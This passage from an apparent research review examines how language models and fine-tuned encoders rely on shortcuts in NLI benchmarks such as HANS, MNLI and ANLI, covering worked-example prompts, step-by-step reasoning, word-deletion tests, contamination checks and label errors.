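- The negation set adds a negated tautology, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each MNLI hypothesis.
- The position set repeats a tautology such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- The style set uses a program to rewrite the MNLI premises in biblical English.

Each model answered under four kinds of prompt. One gave only an instruction, and another added three worked examples from MNLI. The other two were the same prompts with a request to reason step by step.

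The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNLI and HANS with the instruction alone.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
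| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 75.4 | 82.4 | 79.4 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 |

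GPT-4 did far better than fine-tuned BERT, whose accuracy averaged under 10% on each of the three non-entailed sets in *UNMASK*. GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailed overlap pairs but got about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs wrong.

LLaMA2-Chat-13B shows the clearest shortcut. It answered "entailment" for about 98% of the constituent pairs, whether or not that was right. Its 54.3% accuracy on MNLI means that it gave that answer for at most 79% of the pairs there, so it wasn't simply answering "entailment" to everything.

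Mistral-7B did better on the non-entailed pairs than on the entailed ones for all three heuristics. Yuan and colleagues found that it also answers "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI, so part of its 75.9% on the non-entailed constituent pairs comes from a general bias against answering "entailment". They conclude that models consistently favour "entailment" on the HANS sets, but half of the models did better on the non-entailed overlap pairs than on the entailed ones.

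They compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50%, but the step-by-step prompt they print offers three labels. If two of those labels count as non-entailment, the guessing rate is 67%, and Gemini-Pro's 47.2% is further below chance than they suggest.

On paraphrases, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on QQP and 64.2% on PAWS, while Gemini-Pro scored 75.9% and 47.4%. Fine-tuned BERT scores 90.5% on QQP. The prompted models probably score lower on QQP because they have to guess what its annotators counted as a duplicate, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from the training pairs. GPT-4 is unlikely to be worse than BERT at understanding questions.

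### Whether worked examples help

Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy slightly on MNLI, to 61.7%, but lowered it sharply on the non-entailed half of HANS. Accuracy there fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on overlap, from 58.3% to 23.3% on subsequences and from 40.2% to 9.3% on constituents. On the entailed half, accuracy rose above 90% for all three heuristics, so the examples made the model more likely to answer "entailment".

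Yuan and colleagues then replaced the MNLI examples with examples from the set under test, which resembles inoculation without changing the model's weights. Compared with giving no examples, this raised average accuracy across entailed and non-entailed pairs from 76.7% to 88.3% on overlap, from 58.5% to 69.0% on subsequences and from 53.9% to 58.7% on constituents. They report that it was still worse than giving no examples, but that is true only of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, where accuracy was 2 and 5 points lower.

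### Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts

One of the study's main conclusions is that larger models use shortcuts more, unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The LLaMA models are the best test of this because each series comes in several sizes. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the non-entailed pairs without step-by-step reasoning. There are no LLaMA3 results for prompts with examples.

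| Model | No examples: overlap | No examples: subsequence | No examples: constituent | Three examples: overlap | Three examples: subsequence | Three examples: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 75.3 | 59.5 | 33.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 48.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 89.2 | 48.3 | 40.1 | – | – | – |
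| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 | – | – | – |

With three examples in the prompt, the LLaMA2 models get steadily worse as they get larger. Without examples, the 13B model is the worst on two of the three heuristics, while the 70B model is at least as good as the 7B model on all three. The larger LLaMA3 model does better than the smaller one on overlap and worse on the other two heuristics.

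Song and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning a new link between inputs and labels from the prompt, so they also pick up more of any bias in the examples. This fits the results from prompts with examples, but two series of models can't support a general law, especially when the middle-sized model in one series behaves so differently from the other two. When prompted without examples, GPT-4 also beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on every HANS set, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

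### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. The HANS results barely support this when the prompts contain no examples. Across eight models and three heuristics, reasoning raised 11 of the 24 scores on non-entailed pairs, lowered 12 and left one unchanged. GPT-4 improved from 80.0% to 94.0% on the constituent heuristic but dropped from 73.5% to 61.3% on the subsequence heuristic.

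Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 points, but nearly all of the gain came from LLaMA2-Chat-13B. The other seven models gained an average of 0.1 points. LLaMA2-Chat-13B became less inclined to answer "entailment", but no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on non-entailed constituents and fell by 42 points on entailed ones.

Other results support the claim better. With worked examples in the prompt, reasoning raised 16 of the 24 scores and lowered 8. Without examples, it raised accuracy on the negation set for seven of the eight models, although six of the eight also improved on ordinary MNLI.

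Models can also use the shortcut in their written reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea" and answered "entailment".

Yuan and colleagues tried to measure the quality of such explanations automatically. They gave every pair of reasoning steps to a separate NLI model, and counted an explanation as inconsistent if any pair had more than a one-in-three probability of being a contradiction. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations for non-entailed overlap pairs were consistent, even though all its answers were correct. The low figure is probably due to the measure itself. An explanation of why "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer" has to mention both claims,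 and an NLI model may well label them a contradiction.

### Tautologies that may be false

Each hypothesis in the negation set gets one of six phrases, chosen at random. Four are clearly true: "false is not true", "green is not red", "up is not down" and "no square is a circle". The fifth, "nothing comes from nothing", is a philosophical thesis. The sixth, "history never change", is ungrammatical and can mean either that past events stay as they were or that human affairs are always the same, and many readers would reject the second meaning.

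Adding a phrase that might be false to an entailed hypothesis makes the hypothesis neutral, because the premise no longer guarantees all of it. If a reader takes the phrase to be definitely false, entailed and neutral hypotheses both become contradictions, so only hypotheses that were already contradictions keep their label in both cases.

Each phrase appears in about a sixth of the pairs, and each label applies to a third of them. "History never change" therefore puts 5.6% of the labels in doubt if its truth is uncertain, and 11.1% if it is false. Including "nothing comes from nothing" doubles these figures, to at most 22%. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 points, from 85.6% on MNLI to 54.3% on the negation set, so the doubtful phrases can't explain the whole drop. Yuan and colleagues report no human check of the altered pairs.

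The position set is a rough control because its tautologies contain no negation. With five copies of a tautology at the end of the hypothesis, GPT-4 scored 71.2%, compared with 50% to 67% on the negation set across the four prompts. The extra loss on the negation set must come from the negation, the doubtful phrases or both.

### Whether NLI sets still separate models

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether older NLI benchmarks are still useful for comparing large language models. The study tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, with no instruction tuning. The benchmarks were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, Adversarial NLI and αNLI. In αNLI, a model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Each question listed the possible answers by letter, and the model's choice was the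 letter to which it gave the highest probability.

Without worked examples, all the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example helped greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Madaan and colleagues took their examples from the benchmark under test, so their HANS prompts contained HANS pairs. This may explain why examples helped their models when other examples had hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo, since HANS pairs helped GPT-3.5-Turbo too, on average. A base model may also need an example just to recognise the format.

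With examples in the prompt, larger models scored clearly higher on every benchmark except αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama was already close to the top. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks but no more than 70% on Adversarial NLI. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one, so a better model might not score much higher there.

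The benchmarks were less useful for tracking a small model's progress during training. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and it never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI.

These results show that the test sets can rank models, but not that higher-ranked models rely less on shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues did not split their HANS scores by label.

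### HANS scores in 2026

More recent HANS results are mostly for small models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Their developers fine-tuned them from versions of Qwen3.5. For comparison, Delaunay also tested Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, in two answer formats, a single letter and JSON containing its choice and probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent on HANS and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations.

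| Model | e-SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 86.3 | 66.3 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Nimble-9B | 93.7 | 89.3 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Clef-27B | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| Gemma4-8B, single letter | 68.7 | 81.0 |
| Gemma4-8B, JSON | 85.3 | 54.0 |

Gemma scored 27 points higher on HANS when it answered with a single letter than when it answered in JSON. The samples were small, with 300 pairs for the single letter and 150 for JSON, but chance can't explain a difference this large. On e-SNLI, Gemma scored lower with the single letter, so neither format consistently brings out more of the model's ability.

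The smallest decision model was also sensitive to its prompt. When Delaunay added a multiple-choice question about the same pair to the request, 15% of the model's yes-or-no answers on HANS changed. Its errors were concentrated in non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, where the 2024 models also did poorly.

Delaunay gives only overall accuracy for the other models, but a high total sets a minimum for accuracy on each half of the test. Even if Tev1-4B got every entailed pair right, it must have got at least 86.6% of the non-entailed pairs right to reach its 93.3% total. For Clef-27B the minimum is 88%. These models can't be relying heavily on the three heuristics, although their fine-tuning data may have included similar tasks. Gemma's 54.0% is consistent with any non-entailed accuracy from 8% to 100%, so it doesn't rule out heavy reliance on them.

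Very small models can still score close to chance. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.3% on HANS with worked examples. The score rose to 54.9% when the researchers multiplied the output of a few of the model's attention heads by 1.5. Attention heads pass information between words, and the chosen ones help link a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence, such as "the banker" in "the banker who the tourists saw". Without scores by label, it is unclear whether the gain came from better use of grammar or just fewer "entailment" answers.

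No HANS results split by label seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. The by-label results from this year, in *UNMASK*, and from Gao and colleagues, are for fine-tuned models. We therefore don't know how much the leading models still rely on word overlap when prompted, and we can't infer it from the scores of GPT-4 or LLaMA2. Even a high score could reflect memorised test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis try to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts by deleting words.

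### Nested clauses, with and without reasoning

HANS deliberately removes plausibility as a cue. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, instead tested whether models rely on plausibility when a sentence's grammar is difficult. Their dataset, CenterBench, asks comprehension questions and is not an NLI test.

The test set has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. Half of the sentences are plausible. The other half have the same structure but give each noun an action that belongs to another, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Easy questions ask who did what, medium ones ask how many participants there are or what "the entity that was startled" did, and hard ones ask about causes and consequences.

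Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference up to two clauses. From three clauses on, the models did better on the plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to over nine points.

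The table gives Claude's accuracy in per cent.

| Nested clauses | Questions | No reasoning: plausible | No reasoning: implausible | Reasoning: plausible | Reasoning: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Easy | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| One | Medium | 95.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 82.5 |
| One | Hard | 44.5 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| Six | Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Six | Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
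| Six | Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Reasoning reduced Claude's accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3 on easy questions with six clauses. On medium questions, plausibility made almost no difference to Claude without reasoning, but with reasoning Claude scored 9 to 18 points higher on the plausible sentences at every depth. For Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on the plausible sentences overall. Reasoning therefore made all three models more accurate but did not reliably make them less dependent on plausibility.

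The models' written reasoning contains some direct evidence of the shortcut. In one case, Gemini had to work out what a bicycle did and chose "cycled around" because it made sense for a bicycle, although the grammar pointed to "orbited".

The two halves differ in wording as well as plausibility. The implausible sentences use rarer and longer verb phrases, such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at", which are harder to reproduce exactly. The scoring program sometimes rejected an incomplete but correct answer, such as "cross-examined" for "cross-examine the lawyer". Madhusudan and colleagues describe checking and correcting its decisions only for the plausible half, which could slightly widen the gap between the halves. The hard questions may also measure something other than grammar, because Claude without reasoning got only about half of them right even when the sentence had a single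 nested clause.

The comparison with people is too small to be informative. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, and each combination of depth and plausibility had only one sentence and three readers. Their accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% for one, two, three and four clauses respectively. This variation may be due more to the four sentences used than to how people read.

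*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found much less reliance on plausibility in a task closer to NLI. Fourteen models judged whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is believable. Six scored above 95%. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models, matched logical validity 48 percentage points more often than believability. Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched believability 14.5 points more often than validity, which suggests that it judged conclusions partly by whether they sounded true. However, syllogisms are short, and in CenterBench the average advantage for plausible sentences appeared only with three or more nested clauses.

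## Deleting words from benchmark items: shortcuts or memorised data

Deletion tests remove information that people need to find the right answer, such as all the nouns, the word order or the whole premise, and check whether a model still gives the original label. Most other stress tests change a cue but leave enough information for a person to answer correctly. A high score on a deletion test is a warning sign, because the model has found the label without the information that justifies it.

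### Pairs without nouns or word order

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) automatically tagged the words in MNLI by part of speech, then deleted one class of words at a time. BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI, scored 83.7% on the intact development pairs and 69.8% on the same pairs without nouns. For example, it correctly answered "neutral" for the premise "The had been found in a in the" and the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered".

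Some of these correct answers are reasonable. BERT answered "contradiction" for "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", which a person could also work out. Talman and colleagues don't report human accuracy for pairs without nouns, so it is unclear how much of the 69.8% accuracy reflects valid inference from the remaining words.

The effect also depends on the task. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) applied the same deletions to other datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed very high on MRPC, a set of paraphrase pairs, but its performance collapsed on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

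Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, instead shuffled the words of each MNLI pair into 100 random orders, with no word in its original place. When RoBERTa-large had labelled the intact pair correctly, it also labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly. They emphasise that 98.7% of pairs had at least one shuffled version labelled correctly, but a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so this figure means little. Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs, but RoBERTa had labelled all of those pairs correctly, so the comparison favours the model.

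Such results may occur because a shortcut still works on the damaged text. For example, deleting nouns leaves "never" in place. Alternatively, the model may recognise the pair from the remaining words because it saw the benchmark in training. This is a serious possibility for large language models, some of which have probably trained on PAWS.

A model may also restore some of the missing information. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) uses a language model to find the most probable order of shuffled words. Other models lost little or no accuracy when the order was restored this way. Similarly, *Out of Order* (2020) cites evidence that people sometimes ignore word order when one reading is much more plausible than another.

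### Measuring how much performance remains

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate shortcuts from memorisation by testing eight large language models, along with fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa. Because the systems started from different accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retained:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

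The clean score is the model's score on intact pairs, and the perturbed score is its score on damaged pairs. *R* is 100 if the two scores are equal and 0 if the perturbed score falls to chance, which is 33.3% with three labels.

Deleting words also pushes language models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 63% of the intact MNLI pairs and 96% of the pairs with their nouns deleted. Such a model may still assign entailment a higher probability for true entailments than for other pairs, but never a high enough probability to choose it.

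To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis averaged each answer's score over all the pairs with the same kind of damage, then subtracted that average from the answer's score on each pair before choosing the highest. Suppose the average log-probabilities are −0.2 for neutral, −2.5 for entailment and −3.0 for contradiction, and one pair gets −0.3, −1.5 and −4.0. The uncorrected answer is neutral. After subtraction the scores are −0.1, 1.0 and −1.0, so the answer becomes entailment. The correction doesn't require knowing the correct labels, but it needs the whole test set at once. The corrected accuracy therefore measures what information the model still has, not how often a user would get a right answer.

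GPT-4o scored 81.5% on intact MNLI pairs. Deleting the nouns lowered its accuracy by 28.2 points without the correction and by 20.9 with it. The corrected score is therefore about 60.6%, and

*R* = 100 × (60.6 − 33.3) / (81.5 − 33.3) ≈ 57

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report 56, probably because the correction also changes the clean score slightly. Without the correction, *R* would be about 41. The correction makes a larger difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising *R* from 22 to 49.

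### The gap between MNLI and ANLI

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) was an attempt to build a dataset with fewer cues. Annotators saw a premise and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that a strong model would misclassify. A hypothesis that contains cues to its label is unlikely to fool such a model. The model was BERT-large in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. The premises in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, and the third adds news, fiction and other sources.

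The table gives *R* in per cent, with the ANLI figures averaged over the three rounds. The scores for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok are uncorrected.

| System | No nouns: MNLI | No nouns: ANLI | No verbs: MNLI | No verbs: ANLI | Shuffled: MNLI | Shuffled: ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 | 46 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 | 52 | 2 |
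| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 | 42 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 | – | – |

With nouns deleted, the systems that answer directly retained 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The low end of the MNLI range comes from Mistral, whose uncorrected score probably understates what it retained. The two OLMo models scored almost the same on MNLI, so size made little difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the gap comes from the datasets rather than the models.

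That seems right, but the datasets may differ in more than their cues. According to word counts that Talman and colleagues published in 2021, deleting nouns removes an average of 5.6 words from an MNLI premise and 23.5 from a first-round ANLI premise. The ANLI premises come from Wikipedia text, which is full of names, and the tagger counts names as nouns. The performance gap between the datasets is much smaller when verbs are deleted, at 6 points for DeepSeek and 7 for GPT-4o. Deleting numbers barely affected the four open models on MNLI but reduced their performance on ANLI by about a third. ANLI answers therefore seem to depend more on names, dates and quantities, and a model without any shortcuts would probably show some of the same gap.

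Shuffling words, which deletes none of them, also hurt performance much more on ANLI. This too could have another explanation, because ANLI's long premises are harder to put back in order.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained similar shares on the two datasets. It also did better on intact ANLI pairs (77.9%) than on intact MNLI pairs (71.8%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task and urge caution. They state that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral's ratio is only 1.6.

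### Answers without a premise

The most drastic deletion removes the premise, leaving the model nothing to compare the hypothesis with. The six language models with corrected scores still retained 17% to 39% of their performance on MNLI.

If cues in the hypothesis explain this, other damage to the text should also lower models' scores less on easy pairs (those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right) than on hard ones. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo 3 32B, its score fell 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones with nouns removed, 10.2 points less after shuffling and 18.1 points less without the premise. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same pattern.

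The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, and easy pairs lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This deletion removes the negation cues "not", "no" and "never". The tagger normally counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, so keeping adverbs as well usually restores those two cues. Keeping them raised *R* for the four open models from 30–38% to 49–59% on MNLI, but only from 8–23% to 9–28% on ANLI.

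The evidence from the other five language models was much weaker. When nouns were deleted, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on its easy pairs than on its hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference between easy and hard pairs. The MNLI results therefore support the shortcut explanation for three of the eight models and leave it open for the rest.

A model can also use prior knowledge, rather than cues, to answer without a premise. GPT-4o retained 37% on ANLI with no premise, compared with 26% when it had both sentences with their nouns removed. Many ANLI hypotheses are about real people, places and works, so the model may already know whether some of them are true.

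Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clearer case of this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions with evidence passages. Without the passages, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance ability to rank "yes" questions above "no" questions. A classifier that was given only the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were most likely using biomedical knowledge.

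### Looking for the benchmarks in training data

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways. First, they hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. Qwen gave the exact word in 56% of MNLI items, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, its success rate on MNLI fell to 29%, within the 27–34% range for the ANLI rounds.

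The second indicator, Min-K%++, is based on the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words in a text. For OLMo 3 32B it was highest on the first two ANLI rounds, perhaps because the model was trained on their Wikipedia premises. But *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the indicator on OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and found it little better than guessing. Guessing would rank a text from the training data above a similar unseen one 50% of the time. Min-K%++ did so 56% of the time, and only 51% of the time for pretraining text.

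The third check searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. It found matches for 21% of the MNLI premises and over 70% of those in the first two ANLI rounds. A matching hypothesis is better evidence of contamination than a matching premise, because annotators wrote the hypotheses for the benchmark. More than three quarters of the sampled hypotheses were too short to check, and only 18 of the 448 MNLI hypotheses that were long enough had a match.

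Whether a premise was in a model's training data made no clear difference to how well the model handled the pair after words were deleted. Seven of the 80 comparisons between pairs with and without such a premise showed a statistically significant difference, when about four would be expected by chance, and the seven differences went in both directions. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model trained on a Wikipedia sentence was not necessarily trained on the hypothesis or its label.

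The search also missed later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding part of the Flan instruction-tuning collection after the main pretraining, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* lists ANLI and SNLI among its datasets. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers removed Flan text that overlapped with their own evaluation tasks, but the main benchmarks they report do not include MNLI or ANLI. OLMo 3 may therefore have trained on labelled NLI pairs that the search could not find.

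Even a complete search for exact sequences would miss reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report that matching 13-word sequences caught only 6% of the training examples equivalent to problems in one coding benchmark, and 0.1% in another. These rates may differ for NLI pairs, since they are shorter and have less varied solutions.

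### New items that no model had seen

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made 368 new items, using Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For 168 items they followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 they had to avoid MNLI's best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. The paper does not report separate results for these 52.

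The table gives *R* in per cent for the two written styles.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Nouns and verbs only: MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
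| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models retained more accuracy without nouns on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself, so models can reach such scores without having memorised particular test items. Memorisation could still have helped a little on MNLI, because the new items are easier and have stronger cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the new items, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. It scored 41.9% on the "cue-free" items, so those still contain some cues.

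All seven models did better on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones when nouns were removed, and worse when only nouns and verbs were kept. Some of the differences are small for this number of items, and DeepSeek's 4-point advantage without nouns could easily be due to chance. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items and a few unusual ones could affect every score.

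The reversal is hard to interpret because the two styles differ in more than their cues. If only nouns and verbs are kept, the premise "The museum opened in September" and the hypothesis "The museum never opened" become "museum opened September" and "museum opened", and even a careful reader would answer "entailment". A contradiction without negation, such as "The museum opened in May", would still be recognisable after this deletion, but not if its nouns were removed. A model that understood every sentence could therefore show the same reversal. The comparison shows that function words carry much of the information in MNLI-style items, but not whether a model uses them as a shortcut or understands them.

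The labels are also less certain than those of a large benchmark. Fourteen volunteers, none of them native English speakers, checked the items, and most items received only one judgement. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only items whose judgements matched the intended label, which probably removed many of the harder ones. The models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can draw simple inferences without the usual cues, even if they also use those cues when available.

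A model can't have memorised new items, but it may still have trained on MNLI. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the other half too. RoBERTa learned MNLI's cues from labelled training pairs and can apply them to sentences it has never seen. A language model trained on the same pairs could do the same, and its shortcuts would then be a result of contamination.

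## Label errors and gaps in coverage across the sets

A stress test score is only as reliable as the set's labels, and the set covers only the cues the researchers thought of. The sets described so far were labeled in very different ways.

| Set | Source of sentences | What fixes the label | Check | Cue tested | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym Stress Test | MNLI | A dictionary of antonyms | Three people, 100 pairs: 86% right | High word overlap | Every label is contradiction |
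| Numerical Stress Test | Algebra problems | Rules about quantities | Three people, 100 pairs: 91% right | High word overlap | The position of "more than" gives most labels away |
| Tautology Stress Tests | MNLI plus a fixed clause | Logic | 91% agreement for overlap, 85% for length, none reported for negation | Low overlap, "not", long premises | One odd phrase with several possible effects |
| HANS | 30 templates | Grammar | Crowd workers scored 76%, three linguists 97% | Complete word overlap | Few constructions |
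| PAWS | Quora and Wikipedia | Human raters | At least four of five agree on each swapped pair | Word overlap regardless of order | Few borderline cases or easy non-paraphrases |
| Revised SNLI pairs | SNLI, edited by crowd workers | Human editors | Other workers checked; 9% discarded | Cues in the unedited sentence | The edits strengthen other cues |
| Contrast sets | Ten datasets, edited by experts | Human editors | Researchers took four of the tests themselves | Any cue that the edit leaves in place | A pass doesn't rule out a shortcut |
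| UNMASK | MNLI, edited by a language model | A language model | A second language model, and a person for 50 edits | Ten surface patterns | One edit often removes several cues |
| Word deletion | MNLI and other benchmarks | The original label | No human scores for pairs without nouns | Whatever cues survive | The original label may no longer be right |

### What label errors can and can't explain

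Naik and colleagues had annotators check a sample of 100 antonym pairs, and a majority agreed with the label on 86 of them. If the other 14 labels are wrong and the sample is typical, someone who understands every sentence will score about 86% on the set. The best of the six early models scored 36.4%, so label errors can't explain its low score.

If *m* is a model's measured score and *e* is the share of wrong labels, the model's true accuracy lies between *m* − *e* and *m* + *e*, because only the mislabelled pairs can distort the score. With *e* at 14%, the best early model's true accuracy is at most 50.4%, and the upper limits for the other five range from 20% to 29%. These limits are generous because they assume that the model answered every mislabelled pair correctly.

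Label errors make small gaps between strong models unreliable. On the same set, BERT scored 64.6% and RoBERTa 63.9%, a difference of about 11 pairs out of 1,561. The set probably has over 200 wrong labels, so this difference doesn't show which model is better. Label errors are less likely to explain XLNet's 10-point lead over BERT, because the two models would have to differ on more than 150 of the mislabelled pairs, nearly all in the same direction. Above 86%, further gains on this set may even be a bad sign, since a model that always answers "contradiction" gets 100%.

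The 86% is itself an estimate. For a share *p* measured on *n* random examples, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.86 × 0.14/100) ≈ 0.035

The 95% interval runs from roughly 79% to 93%. Even if only 79% of the labels are right, the best early model's true accuracy is at most 57%. Halving the margin would take about 400 checked pairs instead of 100. For the 50 edits a person reviewed in UNMASK, the margin is about eight points either way, as large as most of the probability shifts the program measured.

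Comparing a model's accuracy on two halves of a test gives some protection against label errors. Suppose the test has two possible labels, a share *e* of the examples in each half is mislabeled, and the errors are unrelated to the model's answers. A model with true accuracy *a* then scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, so the gap between the halves shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With 5% errors, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 36. Evenly spread errors can therefore hide some reliance on a shortcut, but only errors that fall more heavily in one half can create a gap where none exists.

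### Where careful readers disagree

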